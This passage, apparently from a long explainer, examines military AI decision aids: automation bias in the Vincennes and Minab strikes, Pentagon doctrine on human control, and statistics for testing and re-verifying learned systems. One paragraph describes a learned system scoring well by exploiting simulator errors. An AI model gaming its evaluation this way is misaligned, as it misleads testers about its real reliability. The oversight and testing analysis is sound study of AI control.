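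The investigators could not explain the mistake. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, examines whether the crew confused the track numbers that the computer had assigned to Flight 655 and another aircraft. If so, the crew may have read accurate figures for the wrong aircraft.

The displays made such errors harder to notice. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so the captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests.

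A better display might not have saved the airliner. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mistaken readings led Rogers to judge the aircraft a threat. Crowe doubted that the reported descent was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. He also thought Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft much as he treated a supposed F-14. Crowe was not neutral, since he was defending the captain and put most of the blame on Iran. But if he was right, almost nothing the crew could have learned in time would have changed the decision, and having a person make it gave the airliner little protection.

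The case supports automating some of the work. The crew was handling a gun battle, a jammed gun and a sharp turn at 30 knots, while a simple program could have compared successive heights and shown that the aircraft was climbing. The case is a weaker argument for automating the decision to fire. Crowe noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and a program that relied on the crew's label would also have treated the airliner as an F-14.

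### Accepting the machine's mistakes

The Vincennes crew misread the situation although the machine's data were right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can lead an operator to follow bad advice or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

Learned systems could make this worse, according to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published with its own observations. When one system combines several steps that people used to check separately, the user may only be able to approve or reject the whole plan. The ICRC warns that the user could become a "rubber stamp". Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, add that the volume of data could overwhelm human oversight. Both reports draw on interviews and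 documents, and Trabucco and Larsen also use case studies. The reports give good reasons to expect the problem but do not measure how often users accept bad advice.

A controlled experiment would measure this by giving some crews deliberately wrong advice and comparing them with crews that had no advice. Suppose it produced these invented results:

| Advice the crew received | Share of wrong decisions |
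|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Correct | 2% |
| Wrong | 40% |

Wrong advice raises the crews' error rate from 10% to 40%, which is strong automation bias. Yet if the software is right 97% of the time, crews that use it make wrong decisions only about 3% of the time (0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 40%), because they err in just 2% of cases when its advice is right. If new enemy tactics reduce the software's accuracy to 70%, the crews' error rate rises to about 13%. The software reduces errors only if it is right more than about 79% of the time. It can therefore be useful despite automation bias, but the bias makes a fall in its accuracy much more harmful.

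The Air Force's DASH figures are not enough to fill in such a table because they do not show how often a person accepted a bad option from the software.

Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force's plans depend on making leaders and operators comfortable with software agents, which will require new doctrine, training and permissions. More trust helps only if operators accept more correct advice without also accepting more wrong advice. Patriot crews in 2003 had little practice in recognising false alarms, and training could give crews that practice by including planted errors.

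### Is a rule easier to challenge than a learned score?

The ICRC considers rule-based outputs easier to predict, explain and understand than learned ones, although rules are less useful for complex judgements that nobody can write down. With the invented points table from earlier, an operator who sees "off the air corridor: 2 points" and knows that the radar is misaligned can subtract those points and see that the aircraft is no longer eligible. With a learned model that shows only "93% hostile", the operator has no such entry to dispute.

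In 15 seconds, however, the operator may not have time to read even four entries. Operators can also get a readable value wrong, as the Vincennes crew's altitude reports show.

Developers can add explanations to a learned score, for example by listing the inputs that affected it most. Experiments on whether this helps have to test explanations of both correct and wrong advice. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of correct advice from 80% to 90%, but also raises acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 60% (invented numbers). Operators would feel better informed but catch fewer errors. The explanation may also be false, as in Autenrieb and Ostermann's sample reply.

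A system's explanation can be clear and accurate and still support the wrong action. For example, a system may recommend a building as a target because a database lists it as a military site, but the database may be out of date. To catch that error, the user needs the date of the evidence and a second source. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can cross-check outputs in this way.

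### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The US military was using Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes.

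As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not released its report and said that the investigation was continuing. Most of what is publicly known about the targeting comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The claims differ in how well the evidence supports them:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Weapons analysts identified Tomahawk fragments, and Iran has no such missiles |
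| The site had looked like a school for years | Satellite images show separate walls and entrances by about 2017, and a football field in 2018 |
| The targeting database still listed the site as military | Officials' accounts of the unpublished inquiry |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Officials' accounts; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg; not confirmed officially |
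| AI chose to attack the school by itself | Not established, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* |

The officials describe an old error that nobody caught. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its job. That would be the second form of automation bias, in which people are reassured by the absence of a warning.

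The case does not show that a learned model failed, because a team using paper files and the same database could have made the same mistake. It is also unclear which parts of Maven, if any, ranked this site, or how long anyone spent reviewing it. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, officials said no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams. A reviewer with a recent image could have seen the football field without understanding the software.

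### Was the review too fast to be real?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long people had to check each target, because several reviewers can work at once and staff can prepare targets long before a war. But Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg the order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise targets.

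Zee News reports that preparing target lists took staff several hours in earlier conflicts but only minutes with Maven. This work included assessing whether each target fitted the operation's objectives. The officials' accounts suggest that much of the time saved went into striking more targets sooner, although it could in principle have been used to check whether each building's database entry was still correct.

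On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced the hearing as an examination of human rights and humanitarian implications (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of effective governance, which may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

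The ICRC argues that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, and that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to meet their legal duty to assess all available information. It also points out that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

Supporters of more automation can answer that slow human review also misses errors. The 2019 note about Minab went unused for years, so more time alone did not solve the problem. Software could search separate databases and compare each target with current maps. Several targeting experts hope for automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg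 that it had already found some anomalies.

In an invented example, five of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian sites. The software flags four of them and, by mistake, 50 real military sites. At two hours per target, reviewers can check the 54 flagged targets in 108 hours, instead of spending 2,000 hours on all 1,000. But if they approve every unflagged target, they approve a strike on the fifth civilian site. Checking a random sample of the unflagged targets would show roughly how many errors the software misses, but would probably not catch that site.

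This use of automation directs people's attention and leaves the decision with them. Software that produces more targets has the opposite effect if the number of reviewers stays the same. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes such a tool and reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

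In April 2026, the Pentagon approved but did not publish a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets. Bloomberg obtained access to the text, which describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

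If "actions" includes firing, this would replace human approval with a human veto. The word could instead refer to less dangerous steps, such as directing a satellite to photograph a site again, and the passages Bloomberg quoted do not make clear which is meant. The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise such systems. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

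Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that "commanders remain in charge of every decision". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Anthropic, whose AI tools the US military used in the Iran operations, fell out with the Pentagon over similar questions. It argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

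The Pentagon's statement to Bloomberg about current practice can be true even if its doctrine foresees something different later. But the statement is about authority, and a commander can have full authority over 1,000 strikes without having time to check them. The statement did not include how long reviewers spend on each target, how often they reject one, or how many planted errors they catch. Those figures would show whether the commander's authority works as a safeguard.

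## How do militaries test a learned system before use?

A reviewer with only a few minutes per target has to assume the software is usually right, and only earlier tests can justify that assumption. Armed forces have tested rule-based software for decades, and much of that practice also works for learned systems, except that methods that depend on reading the code mostly do not.

### Testing written rules

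Testers of a rule-based system start from its requirements. In the invented points table from earlier, where a track becomes eligible for engagement at 9 points, one requirement might be that a track with a valid Mode 4 reply never becomes eligible. Engineers record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests check it. They use this record, called a trace, to find requirements that nobody has programmed and code that no requirement calls for.

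Next, testers run the code. Each "if" creates a yes branch and a no branch, and branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests have run at least once. The points table has four yes-or-no conditions, which makes 16 combinations, so testers can try them all. They would also try speeds just below, at and just above 300 m/s, because programmers easily confuse "above" with "at or above".

Larger systems have too many combinations to test them all. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024, and 30 make more than a billion. Testers can instead use combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between conditions with a small set of tests. For ten conditions, six well-chosen tests cover all four combinations of every pair. They could still miss a fault that appears only with a particular combination of three conditions.

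Developers then connect the software to simulated radars and launchers, and later to real ones. Finally, crews use the system to fire at target drones. Later stages can find faults that earlier ones miss. Tests that covered every branch of the code would not have revealed Patriot's clock error, because the faulty conversion ran all the time and gave almost the right answer in a short test. Testers would have had to run the system for many hours to find it.

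### What carries over to a learned system

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls rule-based AI "just software", for which standard test methods are enough. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many learned components. Their outputs can be hard to predict, can change with a small change in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data.

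A neural network's program is mostly one loop of simple arithmetic, so processing a single track can exercise nearly every branch. Testers can therefore reach almost full branch coverage with one test and learn very little about how the network ranks other tracks. They could instead record which of the network's units switch on, but 100 units have about 10³⁰ possible on-off combinations.

Engineers also can't trace requirements as directly in a learned system. No line of code implements the requirement "rank an airliner below an attacker", so they can trace it only to the training examples and labels meant to teach it, and to test results.

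The older methods still work for the ordinary code around the model, such as the code that reads sensor data or blocks forbidden engagements. Fuzz testing and differential testing suit both rule-based and learned systems. Fuzz testing feeds in random or malformed inputs to see whether anything breaks. Differential testing runs two similar programs on the same inputs and looks for disagreements. If a learned model ranks a track first and the points table ranks it last, testers should find out why, although the learned model may be right.

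The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has a certain property. The invented model from earlier calculates the probability of hostility from z = 0.02 × (speed − 250). This probability rises steadily with speed, so calculating it at 200 and 300 m/s proves that it stays between about 27% and 73% at every speed in that range. No set of tests could try every speed. Proofs about a large network need far more computing and usually cover only small ranges of inputs. They also don't show whether the probabilities match how often such aircraft are hostile.

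### How many trials are enough?

Testers therefore depend heavily on statistics. If a system fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance that n trials pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that testers can rule out |
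|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the maximum acceptable failure rate gives roughly the number of failure-free trials needed. Good systems can also fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, gets through 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials. They have to set the number of trials and allowed failures beforehand, because adding trials until the result looks good makes a bad system more likely to pass.

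Firing that many live missiles is too expensive. At a hypothetical price of $2 million per shot, 299 shots would cost about $600 million.

Testing for mistakes about friendly aircraft takes even more trials. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days in 2003. To show that a system would wrongly label fewer than one in 41,000 friendly flights hostile, testers would need about 123,000 trials without such an error. Recordings of ordinary air traffic could supply that many, but they include few jets returning from combat with a broken transponder, like the Tornado. Testers can't check how many attackers the system misses in the same way, because there are too few recordings of real attacks.

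The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A system that mislabels an aircraft on one radar sweep will probably mislabel it on the next, so ten sweeps of one aircraft don't count as ten trials. Trials also provide evidence only about the conditions they sample. If 15 of the 299 failure-free trials took place under cloud, they rule out only failure rates above about 18% under cloud. Showing a rate below 1% separately for each of eight combinations of weather, time of day and jamming takes 8 × 299 = 2,392 failure-free trials.

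All of this applies to rule-based systems too, but nobody can check a neural network by reading its parameters, so trials are often the main evidence that it works. Trials are weak evidence of how it will perform against an enemy who deliberately looks for cases it handles badly, as the defeats of the Go program KataGo showed.

### What a simulated trial is worth

A simulator might run 100,000 engagements overnight. If the system never failed, testers could say that its failure rate in the simulator is below 0.003%. But suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of real engagements take place under cloud and that the system fails in half of those. Its real failure rate would be at least 2.5%, more than 800 times that 0.003%. If the simulator has no clouds, running it more would not reveal these failures.

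Simulated trials are evidence only to the extent that someone has validated the simulator by comparing its predictions with reality. Suppose it predicts that 90% of shots will hit, and crews fire 20 live missiles under the same conditions. If 14 hit, the simulator is almost certainly too optimistic, because a result that poor would occur only about 1% of the time if the prediction were right. If 16 hit, testers cannot tell whether the prediction is wrong, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Twenty shots can reveal only a large error in the predicted hit rate, but testers can learn more from each shot if they also compare the missile's path, the radar returns and the timing with the simulated ones.

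If developers train and test a learned system in the same simulator, the system may score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulator wrongly makes every missile fired from a certain angle hit, the system may learn through trial and error to favour that angle. A person writing rules is less likely to exploit such an error, because people seldom play millions of simulated engagements. Testers can guard against this problem with live trials and a second simulator built by other people.

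### Which US rules bind

The Pentagon has orders about testing and also advice, and programs can ignore the advice:

| Document | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | Binding | Design, testing and approval of weapons with autonomous functions |
| Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) | Binding | Operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems (February 2025) | Advice | Testing during development |
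| Guidebook on autonomous systems (September 2025) | Advice | Testing of systems that act on their own |
| Chief Digital and AI Office's test frameworks | Advice | Testing of the model, its integration, its use by people and its performance in operations |

The Department of Defense's manual has the most detailed binding rules. Its central safeguard is an independent set of test data that developers never see. This set shares no cases with the training data and must include faulty inputs and situations unlike those in training. The data stay secret because developers who keep testing new versions on the same cases tend to end up with one that suits those cases or did well on them by luck.

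The manual also gives testers access to the training data and requires them to record when and how often developers train the model. Survivability tests must include attempts to corrupt the data, deceive the model and extract information from it. Testers must also examine whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The experiment described earlier, in which crews receive deliberately wrong advice, would be one way to do this.

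Test plans have to measure accuracy, precision and recall. In threat evaluation, precision is the share of tracks labelled hostile that are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile tracks that the system finds. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, and a system finds nine of them but also labels 1% of the harmless tracks hostile. Its accuracy is 99% and its recall is 90%, but its precision is only about 8%, because it raises about 100 false alarms along with the nine correct detections. The manual lets each program set the required values, so two systems could both satisfy it with very different failure rates.

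The manual's largest gap is that it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. This leaves out some of the most relevant systems, including Palmas's drone-defence policy, which was produced by reinforcement learning, and the language models that draft courses of action, which are generative AI. General rules on operational testing still apply to these systems, but without procedures designed for their particular weaknesses. The boundary isn't entirely clear, since the manual lists "hallucinations", a typical failure of generative AI, among the problems testers should plan for. The Department of Defense's guidebook also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

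### Does a decision aid fall under the directive?

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems. Its best-known requirement, quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), is that their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and rank the candidates.

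Under these definitions, Patriot is an autonomous weapon in automatic mode and a semi-autonomous one in semi-automatic mode. The directive appears not to cover a headquarters tool that drafts courses of action and has no link to a launcher, even if the tool has more influence on what gets attacked than the software inside a missile. The manual, however, covers AI-enabled systems that the Pentagon acquires through its normal channels, whether or not they are weapons. Such a tool would therefore need operational testing (unless it used one of the excluded kinds of AI), but not the senior-level approval that the directive requires for certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

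If engineers replace the operator's "approve" button with a "veto" button, a threat evaluator becomes part of an autonomous weapon, even though its model has not changed. It might still not need senior approval, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. This exemption covers much of air defence, but the military must still test exempt weapons.

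### Britain, NATO, China and Israel

Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that British programs must follow. The document applies to AI across defence, including decision aids that are not weapons.

Under principles that NATO members adopted in 2021, each AI application should have well-defined uses, and testing should cover those uses over the application's whole life, through NATO's or the members' own certification procedures. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so how strict a test is depends mostly on the country that runs it, and two allied batteries defending the same city could have passed very different tests.

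Much of the public evidence about China is indirect. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found defence experts who counted testing and evaluation among their military's problems. Such articles describe experts' concerns but do not establish what the armed forces do before they field a system.

The most specific account of Israeli testing comes from journalists at +972 Magazine, which reported in April 2024 that the army had approved Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, after checking a sample of several hundred results and finding about 90% of them correct. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the report is accurate, the sample was large enough to estimate accuracy, since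 300 cases would give a margin of error of only about three percentage points. The debatable decision was then to accept being wrong about one person in ten.

### Are US programs following the guidance?

GAO, the congressional audit agency that investigated the failure at Dhahran, looked at part of this question in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February. GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten projects, which included automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some of the answers:

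- Six of the ten had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service.

Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which the head of the GAO review said was different from a binding instruction. Ten selected projects also can't represent all 378. The answers concern the tenets, so they don't show how many projects had the kind of independent test data the manual requires.

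The office meant to help programs follow the tenets is understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. A council where programs could share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but had not carried them out by October 22, according to KJZZ.

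The operational test office, DOT&E, has shrunk too. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and its contractor support ended, saying some of its functions were redundant. Testing continued because the armed services' own test agencies run the trials. But DOT&E checks their work from outside, and under the manual it decides on exceptions for the programs it oversees. With half the staff, it can examine fewer of those programs closely.

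### Waivers and an overdue directive

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe the board in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* and welcome the removal of many old barriers. They object that the Pentagon has not built up its capacity to evaluate what it adopts, although the strategy's goal is to have new commercial models in use within 30 days of release.

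The board cannot waive the federal law that requires operational tests of major weapon programs before full-rate production. It could presumably waive the rule that testers must withhold data from developers, because that rule is in a Pentagon manual. Congress can stop the board from waiving more rules by writing them into law. A Senate committee took a step toward this in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

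On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires that the AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that agencies test it for security and reliability. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum does not name an office responsible for this assurance or direct any money to it.

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, as Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* explains. The deadline for the update was September 3. No new version was publicly known by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it.

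The Pentagon is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists deadlines for guidance to the armed forces, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none for a revised directive. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version outsiders can check, and the command may start buying systems before anyone outside the Pentagon knows whether the definitions or approval rules have changed.

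### The case for fielding sooner

In January 2026, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (KJZZ). His counter-drone policy applies the same reasoning to approvals. A spokesperson for the task force in charge said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

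ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Hegseth signed on September 28. The memo requires officials to use existing test results from other services or agencies, and to give interim approval when tests point to "low or manageable risk". They may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo does not change the rules on operational use of counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy dated November 5 tells officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The corrections she describes concern who handles legal reviews and do not affect testing.

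An invented example shows how strong the argument for skipping tests can be. Suppose ten drones attack a base each week. The old defence stops 60% of them, and a new learned system should stop 80%. If testing takes 20 weeks, 200 drones arrive in that time, and 40 more get through than if the base had installed the new system immediately. Even if there is a 10% chance that the new system has a serious flaw and stops only 20%, it would stop 74% on average, so installing it untested looks better than waiting.

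The testers' best reply is that the base could run a one-week test instead of a 20-week test or none. Ten trials are enough to find a flaw that large. If the base accepts any system that stops at least five of ten test drones, a sound system passes more than 99% of the time and a flawed one about 3% of the time. An average of two extra drones get through during the week of testing, but the test removes most of the risk of fielding a flawed system.

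Rare failures are harder to rule out, because ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. That would not be a low risk if the failure were firing at a friendly helicopter. The base could still install the system after a week, but require an operator's approval whenever friendly aircraft might be near and keep testing until the evidence supports automatic fire. The memo's interim approvals would allow this. How well those approvals work depends on what officials accept as proof of "low or manageable risk".

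Sharing test results has a similar limit. A result from a desert range can save months for another desert base that faces the same drones. It is much less useful for predicting how the system will perform at a base beside a city airport, where it will encounter birds, helicopters and airliners that were absent from the range.

Other critics of haste argue that testing helps adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will bypass a system if nobody has worked out how it fails. They also note that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, when the board already had the power to waive rules. Test rules were therefore probably not the only cause of delay.

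According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the people setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command promised in a letter of October 19 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. Exercises can be more realistic than laboratory tests, and competitors who try to defeat a system may find weaknesses that its developers missed. But an exercise with 30 engagements and no failures rules out only failure rates above about 10%. Combat provides more trials, but the military may discover a failure only when it kills someone.

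## How can a system stay verified when it changes?

Officials who share test results or give interim approvals assume that the system in use is still the one testers examined. Each test result covers only the version tested, so a military that releases a new version every month must either repeat the tests or show why the old results still apply.

### What counts as a version

Suppose a programmer lowers the speed threshold in the invented points table from 300 to 280 m/s. Only the scores of tracks between those speeds change, each rising by two points. Testers can list the affected cases and retest only those.

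Retraining a neural network produces no such list, because it can change every parameter, and each parameter contributes to the scores of many tracks. The Department of Defense's operational testing manual warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on different hardware.

A version includes more than the model file. If new radar software reports every speed 3 m/s too high, an unchanged model receives different inputs and may rank tracks differently. Changing a threshold or prompt can also change the system's output. A company that hosts the model could change it without telling the crews who use it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to prevent companies, through contracts or other means, from materially modifying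 a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

### Twelve releases a year

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 failure-free trials. Testing twelve releases a year from scratch would therefore take 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials. At the earlier hypothetical price of $2 million per shot, that would cost about $7.2 billion a year. At ten trials a day, testing each version would take 30 days and finish about when the next version arrived.

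Even 3,588 trials do not give 95% confidence for the whole year. A version that fails in exactly 1% of engagements has about a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. If all twelve versions were that bad, the chance that at least one passed would be about 46%. Keeping the risk for the whole year at 5% would take 543 failure-free trials per release, or 6,516 in all.

### When earlier evidence still counts

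Testers can save work if they can show that a change is limited. If developers retrain only the model that estimates aircraft types, the optimiser's code doesn't change, and the existing proofs and tests of that code still apply. But the optimiser may now receive different estimates, so testers still have to check the chain as a whole, though they need not re-examine every part.

A fixed regression set is a collection of recorded cases that every new version must get right. It might include the Tornado's descent in 2003, airliners with broken transponders and every case that an earlier version got wrong. Computers can rerun the set overnight. Passing it is weak evidence of how the new version handles other cases, especially if developers have seen the set and adjusted the model to pass it.

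Comparing the new version with the old one can save even more trials. When the two versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the share of tracks on which they disagree. Suppose tests have shown with 95% confidence that the old version fails on at most 1% of tracks, and the two versions then agree on all of 2,995 independently chosen tracks. This agreement gives 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 0.1% of tracks. The two 5% chances of error add up to at most 10%, so there is at least 90% confidence that the new version fails on at most 1.1% of tracks.

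This comparison can be made without firing missiles or knowing which tracks were hostile. However, the tracks must come from the same mix of situations as the original trials, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain almost no attacks.

The method also works best when retraining has changed almost nothing. If the versions disagree on 2% of tracks, the guaranteed limit rises to 3%, even if every disagreement is an improvement. Analysts then have to find out which version was right on those tracks, but in a set of 10,000 they would have to examine only 200.

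An updated neural network can make new errors even when its average error rate stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each make ten mistakes on 1,000 tracks, an error rate of 1%, but eight of the new version's mistakes are on tracks that the old one got right. Machine-learning researchers call these eight mistakes "negative flips". A crew that had learned to distrust the old version's scores for helicopters near the coast would now have to learn where the new version is unreliable.

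Testers could also give old trials partial credit. If each counted as half a new one, 299 old trials would count as about 150, and 150 new trials would complete the set. Engineers can defend a figure like that for a small rule change by showing which cases the change affects, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate one for a retrained network.

### Freezing the model and releasing in stages

The simplest remedy is to freeze the parameters between releases, so that the version in use is the one testers approved. The test results then remain valid as long as the system's inputs and conditions of use stay the same. But the parameters cannot be adjusted until the next release, even if enemies change their drones or tactics.

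A navy can install a new version on a few ships first. Suppose it goes to two of 40 ships, and each ship has five engagements before the next stage (invented numbers). If a flaw causes one wrong engagement in 100, the ten engagements on those two ships have about a 10% chance of revealing it. Staging is therefore a poor way to find rare flaws, but it limits the harm. The two ships would have 0.1 wrong engagements on average, compared with two if all 40 ships had the new version. The drawback is that neighbouring ships may rank the same track differently for a time.

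### Running the new version silently

In a silent trial, the new version receives the same live data as the old one. Engineers record its recommendations, but crews don't see them. The F-35 test in Nevada was similar, except that the pilot could see both sets of results.

A silent trial exposes the new version to real radar errors and traffic without letting it affect anyone. If an airfield sees 400 harmless tracks a day, a 30-day trial covers 12,000. If the new version never labels one hostile, testers can rule out a false-alarm rate above about 0.025%, provided the tracks are independent. If no attack occurs during the trial, testers learn nothing about how often the new version would miss one.

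Silent trials suit threat evaluation better than weapon assignment. A threat score does not change the aircraft's path until somebody acts on it, so engineers can compare both versions' scores with what the aircraft later did. But if the old version fires at threat A when the new version would have fired at threat B, nobody finds out whether the shot at B would have hit, and every later recommendation is for a battle shaped by the old version's choice. A silent trial also cannot show whether crews would have accepted the new version's mistakes.

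### Watching for distribution shift

A frozen model can become unreliable when its surroundings change, so engineers also need to monitor its inputs. Suppose 5% of the training tracks were slower than 60 m/s, but 20 of the last 100 were. If the mix of traffic were unchanged, the chance of seeing at least 20 would be less than one in a million. The software can then warn the crew that current traffic differs from the training data.

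The presence or absence of such a warning does not establish whether the model's answers are right. A single aircraft flying in a new way will not shift the averages. If the share of hostile tracks rises but each track looks as before, the inputs may not reveal that the model's probabilities are out of date.

Sensitive alarms also go off by chance. If software checks 20 independent features every day and each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, about 18% of days will have at least one false alarm. Crews may start to ignore the alarms. Raising the alarm limits reduces the number of alarms but delays detection of a real shift.

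### Going back to the earlier version

If a new version misbehaves, a crew may be able to reinstall the old one. This restores behaviour that testers have examined, but it brings back the problem the update was meant to solve. Suppose the old version recognises 40% of a new type of drone, while the new version recognises 90% but also labels some friendly helicopters as hostile. During a drone attack with no friendly aircraft nearby, a commander might reasonably keep the new version.

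Reverting to an earlier version works only if someone has noticed the fault and that version is still compatible with the current radar software. Engineers therefore have to store each model with its matching settings and input software. If the system learns in service, they must also save its parameters at regular intervals. They then have to decide how far back to go, which is difficult if an enemy may have been corrupting the data for weeks.

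### A rule-based monitor on one case

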